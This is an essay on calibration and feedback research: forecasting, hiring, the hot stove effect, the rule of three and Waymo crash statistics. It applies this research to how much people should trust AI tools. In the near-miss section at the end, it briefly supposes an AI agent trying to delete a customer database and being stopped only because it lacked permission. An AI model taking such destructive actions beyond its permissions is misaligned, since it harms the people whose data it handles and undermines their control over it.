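In the first experiment, feedback nearly halved people's tendency to forecast inflation too high, but it also made their individual forecasts more erratic. The two effects cancelled out, so the average size of the errors did not change.

Learning the outcomes of similar questions doesn't always reduce overconfidence. In their first experiment, Sieck and Arkes asked 114 students to imagine that they were lawyers evaluating potential jurors. The students used each juror's age, political party, drinking, religious attendance and opinion of premarital sex to guess whether the juror thought terminally ill patients should be allowed to end their own lives. Half of the students learned the juror's real answer after each of 120 cases, and then everyone judged 60 more without feedback. Among students working without other help, those who had received feedback were overconfident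 by 0.13 and those who had not by 0.15, a difference that was not statistically significant.

One possible reason is that an inflation outcome gives more information than a juror's verdict. Someone who forecasts inflation of 1.11% and then sees 0.48% learns that she was too high and by how much. A student who guesses wrong about a juror learns only that she was wrong, and she can easily decide that the juror was unusual. Sieck and Arkes's statistical equation, which used the same five facts, also got about a quarter of the jurors wrong.

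The effect of feedback also depends on whether it surprises people. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) compares two earlier experiments with opposite results. Arkes and colleagues gave people five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who saw their results became slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while the others were overconfident. Stankov and Crawford gave people feedback on a vocabulary test, and their overconfidence increased, presumably because they thought they were doing better than they were. Stone and Opel conclude that the effect of feedback on overconfidence depends on how accurately it shows people their overall performance.

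### Confident mistakes

When people see the right answer to a question they got wrong, they are more likely to remember it if they had been very sure of their wrong answer. Butterfield and Metcalfe described this in 2001, and psychologists call it the hypercorrection effect. In a typical experiment, people answer general-knowledge questions, rate their confidence, see the correct answers and later take the test again. The usual explanation is that a confident mistake is surprising, so people pay more attention to the correction. They may also know more about subjects they feel sure about, which makes the right answer easier to remember.

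This seems to conflict with Mannes and Moore's finding that the most confident people adjusted their estimates least after feedback, but the tasks were different. In hypercorrection experiments, people receive the correct answer to a particular question and can replace the old one, whereas Mannes and Moore's participants had to change how they made later estimates. Someone who is certain that a chatbot has read all of a long contract may never forget learning that it read only the first half, but she could still be too sure of her next belief about the chatbot.

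The correction also needs repeating, because people who forget the correct answer tend to go back to the mistake they had been sure of (Butler, Fazio and Marsh, 2011, *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return*).

### Showing people their own calibration

People who see outcomes one at a time have to work out for themselves how often they were right at each level of confidence. Calibration feedback gives them these figures. In a 1980 experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, which Stone and Opel summarise, people answered 200 general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions. After every session they saw their scores and a graph of their calibration, which they discussed with an experimenter for five to ten minutes. Their calibration clearly improved, and almost all of the improvement came after the first session.

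Stone and Opel tested whether this kind of feedback teaches the same skill as learning more about the subject. They showed 100 slides of artworks to 84 students with no background in art history. For each slide, the students gave the probability that the work came from the later of two periods. Stone and Opel then split the students into three groups.

One group of students received calibration feedback, which Stone and Opel call performance feedback. It consisted of a personal graph and a few minutes of advice, mostly about avoiding extreme probabilities. Another group heard a 30-minute lecture on the features of each period, then practiced on 20 slides. A third group did an unrelated task. All three groups then judged 100 new slides, half hard and half easy.

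| Before → after | Calibration feedback | Lecture | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, hard slides | 0.188 → 0.106 | 0.176 → 0.184 | 0.188 → 0.168 |
| Overconfidence, easy slides | 0.042 → −0.022 | 0.041 → 0.112 | 0.049 → 0.023 |
| Discrimination, hard slides | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Share right, hard slides | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Brier score, hard slides | 0.293 → 0.259 | 0.287 → 0.233 | 0.286 → 0.273 |

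(Discrimination here is the resolution part of the Brier score, so higher is better.)

Calibration feedback reduced the students' overconfidence but didn't make them any better at telling the periods apart. The lecture made them much better at this, but their confidence rose at least as fast as their accuracy. On the easy slides it rose faster, and their overconfidence nearly tripled. Stone and Opel suspect that the lecture was too definite about the features of each period, so students who had learned them expected to get nearly everything right. A training course that lists what an AI tool is good and bad at could have the same effect.

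On the hard slides, the lecture group still had the best Brier score of the three groups, because its gain in knowledge outweighed its overconfidence. The lecture would have been the better preparation for picking out the Renaissance works from a pile, but to decide when to call in an expert, the students would have needed probabilities they could take at face value.

The calibration group improved mainly by avoiding extreme answers. After the feedback, most of these students' probabilities were between 0.3 and 0.7, which was sensible for the hard slides but slightly underconfident for the easy ones. A general instruction to be less sure can therefore make people underconfident on easy cases, which is a reason to give separate calibration feedback for easy and hard cases.

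### Making the feedback hard to ignore

Sieck and Arkes wanted to reduce overconfidence because people in hospitals and firms often don't use statistical aids that outperform their unaided judgement. After a highly accurate aid for diagnosing heart disease became optional in one emergency room, physicians used it for only 2.8% of patients.

Many of the students judging jurors could click a button to see the equation's prediction. Sieck and Arkes had told them that the equation was right on 77% of the cases used to build it, and it was right on 74% of the new cases. In the first experiment, students with the button used it in fewer than half of the cases and were right about 65% of the time. Afterwards they estimated how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation. Students who had received outcome feedback estimated 49%, and students who had received none estimated 61%.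 Both groups had been right in only about a quarter of those cases.

In the second experiment, 148 people received outcome feedback. Some of them also saw bar charts of their average confidence beside their share of correct answers, and had to say whether each chart showed overconfidence. The charts had no detectable effect. Overconfidence was 0.06 among people who saw them and 0.07 or 0.08 among those who did not, so there was little left for the charts to correct. Sieck and Arkes also suspected that people could look at a chart, answer one question about it and then forget it.

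For the third experiment, the researchers therefore made the feedback harder to ignore. After seeing the chart, students had to type in from memory their average confidence, their share of correct answers, and which way and how far to adjust their confidence. They could not continue until their answers were right. In a small check without the equation, this lowered average confidence from 75% to 71% and had no clear effect on accuracy.

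In the main experiment, with 75 students, overconfidence was 0.06 among those who had this enhanced feedback and 0.10 among those who did not. Both groups were on average 74% confident, so the improvement came from accuracy. Students with the enhanced feedback were right 68% of the time, against 64% for the others. They had learned that their own judgement was weaker than they thought, so they made more use of the equation, which was better than their judgement, looking at it in 68% of cases, against 48% for the others.

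They could have done better still by copying the equation every time. They also still overestimated how often they were right when they disagreed with it, putting the figure at 54%, which was 34 percentage points too high. People who use an AI system could separately track how often they are right when they overrule it, because a good overall record can hide poor results in those cases.

### A three-year tournament

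Laboratory experiments usually last an hour or two, so they can't show whether better calibration lasts in ordinary life. Moore and colleagues used data from a forecasting tournament sponsored by a United States intelligence research agency. Over three years, 2,860 volunteers made almost half a million forecasts on 344 questions about world events, such as who would win Taiwan's presidential election. The questions had clear resolution rules, and forecasters saw their Brier scores on a leaderboard that updated whenever a question closed.

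On average, the forecasters were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely and were right 63.3% of the time. That is 2.1 percentage points of overconfidence, although the paper's abstract gives the figure as 3%. Moore and colleagues contrast this with an average of 9% in a review of earlier studies. The forecasters were most overconfident when they were surest, and outcomes they called certain happened only 84% of the time.

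Moore and colleagues randomly assigned some of the volunteers to an hour of online training before they made any forecasts. The training taught them to ask how often similar events had happened before, warned them about overconfidence, and included a test with feedback on their accuracy. Among people who worked alone, trained people were overconfident by 2.0 points and untrained people by 4.3. The benefit lasted through the forecasting year. Working in an online team mainly improved accuracy, and trained people in teams were overconfident by only 0.7 points.

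The effect of the regular scores is less clear, because everyone received them and there was no group without feedback for comparison. The forecasters were well calibrated from the start, and those with three years of experience were no better calibrated than those with one. This suggests that repeated feedback was not the main reason for their good calibration. The forecasters were also unusual in that about a quarter had doctorates, and many spent several hours a week on their forecasts for a few hundred dollars a year.

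Moore and colleagues compare their tournament forecasters, whose Brier scores averaged 0.14 in the last week before a question closed, with the meteorologists, who averaged 0.13. The forecasters' score is impressive, but many of the questions may have been nearly settled by then, and Brier scores from different tasks are hard to compare.

### When good feedback isn't enough

Competitive chess seems to give players all the feedback they need to judge their own skill. Games have clear results, and each player has an Elo rating that goes up when they do better than expected and down when they do worse. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. A player who is 100 points stronger should get about 64% of the points, so someone who thinks she is 100 points better than her rating expects about 6.4 points from ten games against opponents with the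 same rating as hers, while her rating predicts five.

Workplace Insight's *Accurate feedback doesn’t necessarily dent people’s overconfidence* reports on a study of 3,388 players in 22 countries. Most believed their true ability was higher than their rating, and many predicted better results in imaginary ten-game matches than their past games justified. Several months later, these beliefs had hardly changed, even though the players had new ratings by then. Lower-rated players were the most overconfident. Ratings lag behind players who are improving quickly, so some players may have been underrated, but it is hard to believe that most of such a large group were.

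The researchers suggest that players concentrate on the results that suit them and discount the rest. The question players are asked may also matter. Keren's bridge players estimated their chances in a single contract, which they either made or didn't. The chess players were judging their "true" ability, and a player can tell herself that a lost game didn't reflect it. If the same applies to technology, asking someone how many of an AI system's errors she expects to miss in the next 50 documents will be more useful than asking whether she is good at spotting them.

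Sanchez and Dunning (2018), in *Overconfidence among beginners*, gave beginners tasks such as learning to diagnose invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms that were only partly reliable. The participants were not overconfident at first, but after a few cases their confidence rose well above their performance because they had already formed elaborate, mistaken theories about how to do the task. Later cases challenged those theories, and confidence levelled off for a time while performance slowly improved. Then confidence began to rise again.

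The riskiest time with a new tool may therefore be just after the first few successes, when the user has a theory about what it can do but has seen few cases that test it. That is a good time to start writing down probabilities. Confidence can rise again later, so she should keep checking her calibration after the first bubble of overconfidence has passed.

People also fail to apply what they have learned to the next situation. In *How egocentrism and optimism change in response to feedback in repeated competitions*, Rose and Windschitl (2008) had pairs of students compete at trivia. Before each round, each student estimated their chance of beating the other in each of ten categories. One student had to win each category, so the average chance was 50%. In the first round, students who would later receive full feedback gave themselves about a 65% chance in easy categories and 30% in hard ones.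 They thought about how well they would do and forgot that the category would be just as easy or hard for their opponent.

These students then saw both players' scores after each round. By the third round, the gap between their estimates for easy and hard categories had shrunk only from 35.7 to 33.7 percentage points. Each round had new categories, and students may have thought that a result in one was unrelated to their chances in another. Over four experiments, Rose and Windschitl found conditions in which the bias shrank, but the students did not apply the lesson in new contexts. They cite a similar result from an earlier auction study, in which bidders learned to stop overbidding against two rivals, then overbid again when they faced five.

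People who use an AI system for many jobs can become more cautious about one job while staying overconfident about others. A lawyer who has learned to distrust a chatbot's citations may still accept its arithmetic without checking, so she would need feedback on the arithmetic too.

### Matching feedback to the problem

The parts of a Brier score can help someone choose what kind of feedback to get. If her high-confidence answers are right much more often than her low-confidence ones, but all her confidence ratings are too high, calibration feedback should help. If her answers are right equally often at every confidence level, she needs to learn more about the task, and she should then score her confidence again in case it has grown more than her knowledge.

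| Feedback | What it improves | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes from similar cases | Can reduce overconfidence or stop it growing | May do nothing if each outcome says little |
| The right answer after a confident mistake | The particular belief that was wrong | The old error can return |
| Calibration feedback with personal advice | Overconfidence | Doesn't improve discrimination; can cause underconfidence on easy cases |
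| Calibration feedback that people must recall and turn into an adjustment | Overconfidence and use of a better aid | People still overrate their decisions to overrule the aid |
| Teaching about the task | Discrimination and accuracy | Can increase overconfidence |
| Training in probability, with regular scores | Overconfidence, for up to a year | Tested on unusually committed volunteers |

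## Finding the outcomes that experience hides

The students who received feedback on their guesses about jurors saw the right answer after every case, but a manager sees outcomes only for the people she hires. This is called selective feedback, because her own judgement determines which outcomes she sees. She can study every one of them honestly and still come to believe something false about her own skill.

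### The applicants who were turned down

Einhorn and Hogarth, in *Confidence in Judgment* (1978), tried to explain why people are so confident in judgements that research shows to be poor. Their model, which they summarise in *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981), assumes that people judge in order to act and usually can't observe what would have followed from the action they rejected. In hiring, for example, the outcomes an employer sees depend partly on the employer's skill at judging applicants, but also on the base rate (the share of applicants who would succeed anyway), the selection ratio (the share who are hired), and the effect that being hired has on a person.

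An invented company shows how these combine. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job that 700 of them could do well, and a manager hires 200. The Personality Project, a website on personality research, gives a formula for the share of all applicants who are both hired and good:

good hires = BR × SR + φ × √(BR × (1 − BR) × SR × (1 − SR))

BR is the base rate, here 0.7, and SR is the selection ratio, here 0.2. φ (phi) is the correlation between the manager's decisions and the applicants' real ability. It is zero if her choices are no better than random, and negative if she tends to prefer less able applicants. Suppose also that training enables half of the hires who would otherwise have failed to succeed.

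| Manager's judgement | Hires who succeed without training | Hires who succeed with training | Rejected applicants who would have succeeded without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly backwards (φ = −0.1) | 61% | 80% | 72% |
| Worthless (φ = 0) | 70% | 85% | 70% |
| Useful (φ = 0.2) | 88% | 94% | 65% |

The manager sees only the results with training. If her judgement is slightly worse than chance, four in five of her hires still succeed, and she will probably think she is good at spotting talent, even though picking applicants at random would have given her a better result. To discover this, she would need to know about the rejected applicants, who now work elsewhere.

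Bishop and Trout, in *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*, describe a senior philosopher who takes job interviews very seriously and has hired some impressive junior colleagues. Since most applicants for philosophy jobs are good, he might have done just as well without interviewing anyone. Bishop and Trout think people in his position often can't get a comparison group, but they are worried that such people don't realise how serious a problem this is.

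Occasionally someone does get to see the missing outcomes. *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* recounts how the Texas legislature made a medical school in Houston admit 50 applicants in 1979 whom it had rejected largely because of impressions from unstructured interviews. Richard DeVaul and colleagues reported in 1987 that these students did about as well as the ones the school had initially accepted. This suggests that the interviews had added very little, though it doesn't show that the school could have admitted anyone at all, because these students had all been good enough to get an interview.

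People seem to find interviews convincing even when the interviews contain no information. *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* describes experiments in which some interviewees chose their answers by a random rule. Participants said they would rather have a random interview than none.

### Predictions that people make come true

Einhorn and Hogarth's other example is a waiter in a busy restaurant who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well. He gives those customers better service, and they leave good tips. This seems to confirm his theory every evening, but he may have no ability to spot generous customers, since the better service could itself have earned the tips.

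The waiter could test his theory by giving poor service to some of the people he expects to tip well and good service to some of the others. But if his theory is right, the test will cost him money, and he thinks he already knows the answer. Einhorn and Hogarth doubt that people who understand this problem would always choose to find out.

Software can create the same kind of loop. If a search engine predicts that people will click on a link and therefore puts it at the top of the page, more people will click on it. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, a 2014 paper, proposes a way to detect such effects by introducing small random variations and measuring what follows. Its pilot study used a predictive system inside a working search engine. Small variations do less harm than the waiter's experiment, in which some customers get terrible service.

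A manager who introduces an AI tool may do what the waiter does. If she expects the tool to suit her best team, she may give that team the most training and the easiest project. She will then learn little about the tool from the project's success, because she doesn't know how the team would have done without it.

### The answers nobody checked

People who review an AI system's answers often miss the outcomes of the answers they accept. Suppose a system answers 1,000 customer questions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer checks the 200 answers that look odd to her and finds 30 errors. The 800 she accepts without checking contain the other 70, so 91.25% of them are right, but she sees none of those errors. Her experience would have been the same if the 800 had contained no errors, or 300.

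She does have some ability to spot errors. Of the answers she found odd, 15% were wrong, against 8.75% of the rest. If she had chosen 200 answers at random, she would have caught about 20 errors instead of 30. But she is likely to overrate this ability, because she remembers catching 30 errors. Einhorn and Hogarth cite experiments by William Estes in which people remembered outcomes as counts rather than proportions. To turn her count into a proportion, she would need to know that there were 100 errors to catch.

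The reviewer learns from odd-looking answers but then relies on ordinary-looking ones. This mismatch resembles the one between Yue's toy inbox and her real one.

She can fix this by checking a random sample of the answers she accepted. If she checks 80 of the 800, she should find about seven errors, and the chance of finding none is less than one in a thousand. Seven errors would give her a first, rough estimate of the error rate, 8.75% with a standard error of about three percentage points.

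To get the system's overall error rate, she has to weight the two groups by their size:

error rate = 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 8.75% = 10%

If she pooled her checks, she would count 37 errors in 280 answers, or about 13%. That is too high, because odd-looking answers make up most of what she checked but only a fifth of what the system produced.

The sample has to be properly random. If she picks the 80 accepted answers that bother her most, she will learn about those 80 and still know nothing about the others. She should also check them against a reliable source, because these answers have already looked fine to her once. (A sample of this size will almost certainly miss an error that occurs once in 10,000 answers, however carefully she checks.)

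### Putting failure down to luck

People can also see an outcome and explain it away. In 1983 Thomas Gilovich asked people who bet on football games to record their thoughts about the results. As Bishop and Trout recount, the gamblers spent more time on their losses than on their wins. They tended to blame losses on flukes and treat them as "near wins", but they accepted wins at face value.

Blaming luck looks like biased reasoning, but it can also come from reasoning quite well from a bad starting point. Grossman and Owens (2011), in *An Unlucky Feeling*, designed an experiment to separate these two explanations. People took a ten-question logic quiz and gave probabilities for every possible score before the quiz, after it, and again after feedback. The feedback was a slip showing the true score plus a random number from −2 to 2, and participants knew that all five numbers were equally likely.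 Some people estimated their own score, and others estimated that of a randomly chosen participant.

An earlier version of the paper, which Grossman and Owens released in 2010, gives the average overestimates in points out of ten.

| Whose score | Before the quiz | After the quiz | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | 1.40 | 1.14 | 0.67 |
| Someone else's | 0.47 | −0.23 | −0.05 |

The slips were fair on average. Yet even after seeing them, people overestimated their own scores by about two-thirds of a point, so they also thought their slips had been unlucky. People who estimated someone else's score didn't make this mistake.

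Suppose a woman scored 4 and her slip also says 4. Before seeing the slip, she thought that scores of 5, 6, 7 and 8 were equally likely. She can now rule out 7 and 8, because luck can't change the number on a slip by more than two points. The slip is equally consistent with 5 and 6, so she should expect a score of 5.5 and conclude that luck lowered the number on her slip by 1.5 points. She has applied the rules of probability correctly, but her conclusion is wrong because she ruled out a score of 4 before she saw the slip.

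Grossman and Owens found that most of their participants' overconfidence arose in this way. On average, people changed their estimates slightly more than the rules of probability required, and most reacted about equally to good and bad news. Only a few, whose starting beliefs were very inaccurate, seemed to discount bad news. In other experiments, people have discounted bad news about how they ranked against others, so such comparisons may introduce a bias that was mostly absent here.

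These participants also knew exactly how much luck could matter. Someone whose AI project has failed doesn't know this, so she can blame as much of the failure on bad luck as she likes. One precaution is to write down, before the project starts, which events would count as bad luck if it failed and which would count as good luck if it succeeded.

Even after the feedback, people overestimated how they would do on the second quiz almost as much as they had on the first. They apparently took the feedback as information about one quiz and not about their ability. A user can make the same mistake if she corrects an AI system's wrong answer but doesn't lower her confidence in its next answer of that kind.

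### Seeming to have known all along

After an event, people tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which is called hindsight bias. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff published experiments in which people read short accounts of unfamiliar events, including a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how the war had ended, giving different groups different endings. People who had been told an ending thought it was more likely than people who had been told nothing did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know the outcome.

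Hindsight bias makes it harder to learn from a failure because it makes the failure seem less surprising. Suppose a user is 90% sure that an AI system's answer is right, and it is wrong. If she later remembers being only 60% sure, she will think her Brier score for that answer was 0.36, when it was actually 0.81. She may conclude that she had sensible doubts and needn't change anything.

Hindsight can also make people unfair to a tool or to a colleague who relied on it, because once an error is known, it seems that anyone should have spotted it. A probability written down in advance helps in both cases because it records how predictable the error seemed at the time.

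### Confidence and the appetite for feedback

*Confidence Regulates Feedback Processing During Human Probabilistic Learning* (Ben Yehuda, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people pay less attention to feedback as they become more confident. In the first two experiments, with 25 people in each analysis, participants learned which of two mouse buttons went with each of two pictures. A smiling or displeased face followed each response, but it was misleading a quarter of the time. After each face, participants said how sure they were that they had clicked the right button. They had 16 attempts with each pair of pictures before starting again with a new pair.

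Confident participants changed their beliefs less after unexpected negative feedback. In the second experiment, their electrical brain responses to feedback were also weaker. In a third experiment, participants sometimes had to pay for feedback, and their confidence, not their actual accuracy, guided whether they bought it.

Ben Yehuda and colleagues suggest that this is a "feature" of human learning and not a "bug". It was reasonable in their task, because the right button for a picture never changed. Once people had learned it, a displeased face was usually a false alarm, and paying for more faces would have wasted money.

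A reviewer who checks only when she feels doubtful can miss errors where she is wrongly confident, so she should decide in advance how many random checks to make.

### The hot stove effect

Selective feedback can also make people trust something too little. Mark Twain observed that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but it won't sit on a cold one either. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) named the hot stove effect after this observation. Because people repeat what has worked and avoid what hasn't, they abandon a good option that happens to start badly and never see the later results that would have changed their minds.

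Suppose 1,000 people try an AI tool that is right 80% of the time, and each of them gives up if it makes at least two errors in the first three uses. The chance of this is:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

About 104 people will therefore abandon a tool that is right 80% of the time. Most of them will have seen one right answer in three, and a few will have seen none. If they judge the tool by what they saw, their estimates of its accuracy will average about 31%. The other 896 people keep using it, and their estimates gradually approach 80%. The average estimate across all 1,000 is then about 75%, even though everyone has reported their own experience accurately.

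If the tool is right only 40% of the time, about 35% of users will see no more than one error in their first three uses and will think too well of it. They will keep using it, see more errors and lower their estimates. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell describes how people who avoid whatever looks bad correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. He extends the argument to people who use a disappointing option less often without giving it up, and so collect less evidence about it than they would about an option they liked.

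People don't have to dislike machines for this to happen, though the effect will be worse if they give up on software more quickly than on a colleague. Denrell and March found that it produces a bias against risky and novel options in particular. A new AI tool with uneven results is both risky and novel, so some apparent resistance to change may be a reasonable response to a few bad early experiences.

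Learning more slowly makes users less likely to abandon the good tool. If they wait for ten uses and give up only after at least five errors, the share who abandon it falls from 10.4% to 3.3%. But Denrell and March point out that slower learners also spend longer with options that really are bad. The tool that is right 40% of the time would make six errors on average in ten uses, compared with fewer than two in three uses. That many errors may be acceptable when drafting emails but not when calculating drug doses.

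### When too much trust lasts, and when too little does

Too much trust in a tool tends to correct itself when using the tool exposes its errors. A programmer who expects too much of AI-written code will soon trust it less if its errors make her program crash. A colleague who stopped using it after two early crashes gets no such correction, so his distrust can last for years. In this kind of work, undertrust is likely to last longer than overtrust.

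Experience may not correct overconfidence when nobody looks at an answer again after accepting it. A lawyer who relies on an AI system's summaries of contracts may not discover a missing clause unless there is a dispute about it. She can become more confident with each summary while learning almost nothing about whether the summaries are right. Her colleague who reads every contract himself may be just as wrong in trusting the system too little, and his error can also last if he never compares the summaries with what he has read.

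The lawyer who trusts the system needs to check a random sample of the summaries she accepted. Her colleague needs to try the system again on work where a mistake would do no harm, such as 20 old contracts he already knows well. If the system summarises contracts correctly 80% of the time, he should expect about 16 good summaries, and the chance of getting 10 or fewer is only about 1 in 400.

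## Reading a record without failures

Suppose the lawyer who distrusts the AI system tries it on 20 old contracts and finds no errors in the summaries. This doesn't show that the system no longer makes mistakes, because a system that gets one contract in ten wrong still has about a 12% chance of producing 20 correct summaries in a row.

### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability p on each use, and the uses are independent, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

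(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n uses without a failure is about 3/n. This gives about 1% after 300 uses and 15% for the lawyer's 20 contracts, for which the exact bound is 13.9%.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand made the rule of three known in medicine with their 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it when they read of a complication rate of zero or have not yet had a disaster themselves. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication can rule out a rate above 3% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 2%.

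The result is an upper bound on the failure rate rather than an estimate of it, so the true rate may be far lower. If the rate were higher than 3/n, a record without failures would occur less than one time in twenty. The probability that the rate is below 3/n may not be 95%, because it also depends on what else is known about the system.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people should use whatever else they know, and that "it is better to be candid than conservative". If a user has had one failure in 100 uses of very similar tools and none in 50 uses of a new one, one in 150 is a reasonable guess for the new tool's failure rate. Starting with no opinion is hard, because two standard ways of representing ignorance give different average failure rates, 1.9% and 1.0%, after 50 uses without a failure.

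Cautious bounds can also mislead when people combine them, a problem that *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises. Suppose a process has ten steps, and each step has passed 300 separate tests. The bound for each step is 1%, so a manager might add the ten bounds and report a risk of 10%. But if every step failed 1% of the time, the chance of passing all 3,000 tests would be about one in 12 trillion. The right bound for the whole process is still about 1%.

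The rule of three is also valid only if someone would have noticed a failure and future uses resemble past ones, so more trials on her toy inbox would not have helped Summer Yue.

### 275 million miles

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet is no worse, it would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death:

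3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about four million injury-free miles would be enough to match that rate.

Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers could easily fail the test for deaths, because it would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without one. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. If the fleet had the same death rate as human drivers, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving by the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before selling them, and would need other kinds of evidence.

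Driverless Future calls such claims untenable and points out that the calculation assumes that accidents are independent and happen at a constant rate. Neither assumption holds for real fleets, because developers keep changing the software and one fault can affect every car that runs it. But these facts make a clean record less informative. A company that has replaced its software can't count all the old miles as tests of the new version.

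### What driverless cars have shown so far

By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. This is almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock asked for, but it included fatal crashes. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes a crash in San Francisco that involved an empty Waymo and killed one person, and another in Arizona in which a motorcyclist died after hitting a Waymo. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo does not appear to have been at fault in any of these crashes.

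Human death rates also include crashes that a driver didn't cause, so leaving these deaths out would make the comparison unfair. Two deaths in 271.3 million miles would be compatible with a rate as high as 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to test its effect on deaths.

The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 55 crashes. It had no such crashes in three of its five cities, but these three records are not equally good evidence.

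| City | Miles (millions) | Upper bound, crashes per million miles | Human rate, crashes per million miles | Chance of no crashes at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 | less than 0.01% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 15% |

In Los Angeles, the bound is well below the human rate. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same distance, so luck could easily explain why Waymo had none. Austin is borderline, because its bound rises to about the human rate with a two-sided 95% confidence interval, which replaces the 3 in the rule with 3.7.

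These figures come from Waymo, but an independent comparison also favours its cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a person would normally report to the police. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that, over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of these crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. IIHS couldn't calculate a rate for any other company because none had published how far its cars had driven.

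A crash count is very hard to interpret without mileage. According to the Los Angeles Times, Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025. From 2023 to 2026, the company's crash rate fell from about 57 crashes per million miles to fewer than six.

The record also covers only certain conditions. Waymo's cities have little snow, and its published comparison leaves out freeways, where it has driven far less. Its low crash rate on city streets in mild weather doesn't show how safely it would drive on an icy freeway.

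### Rare failures in experience

Someone with a clean record of 50 uses rarely thinks about a 6% upper bound. If a tool fails 1% of the time, 60.5% of people will see no failure in their first 50 uses:

0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605

After 50 uses, no user's own record can show the true failure rate, because the lowest possible rate above zero is one failure in 50, or 2%. Most users will have seen no failures, and the rest will have seen a failure rate at least twice the true one. Under the simple learning rule, users who had seen no failures would be almost certain that the next use would succeed.

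In *Small Feedback-based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-based Decisions*, Barron and Erev (2003) had people choose hundreds of times between unmarked buttons and see what they won or lost after each click. Participants tended to choose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they were. People who read a description of a gamble usually make the opposite error.

*Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared people who read the odds with people who learned about the options by sampling them as often as they liked before making one real choice. One problem offered a certain loss of 3 or a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Among those who read the odds, 36% chose the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled.

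They had typically drawn only about 15 samples across both options. Someone who draws seven times from the risky option has a 48% chance of never seeing the large loss. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that such samples explained the result, so people were responding sensibly to what they had seen. Sampling is probably a large part of the explanation, but not all of it. In 2009 Ungemach, Chater and Stewart made sure everyone saw rare outcomes exactly as often as the odds implied, and the difference between choices based on experience and choices based on description shrank but did not disappear.

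Two people in the same office can therefore misjudge the same AI tool in opposite ways. An employee who has used it 50 times without trouble may ignore a 1% failure rate, while a colleague who has only read about a failure may give it too much weight. The colleague needs some experience with the tool, and the employee needs to see the combined record of everyone who uses it. If 100 employees each use it 50 times, they will have about 50 failures in total, though most of them will have seen none.

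### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused a failure but by chance did not. It should usually make people more worried, but they often record it as a success.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked people to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded in one, failed in another, and escaped failure only by luck in a third. People rated the lucky manager almost as highly as the successful one and much more highly than the one whose mission failed. In another task, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a possible storm. Those who knew that earlier missions had narrowly escaped damage were more willing to drive on, even though they had the same information about the odds as the others.

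The way a near miss is described, however, affects how people respond to it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took fewer precautions against hurricanes after hearing that earlier storms had left a house unharmed. Details of how close the damage had come made them more cautious. A report that an AI agent "recovered from an error" may therefore make people less cautious, while a report that it tried to delete the customer database and happened to lack permission may make them more so.

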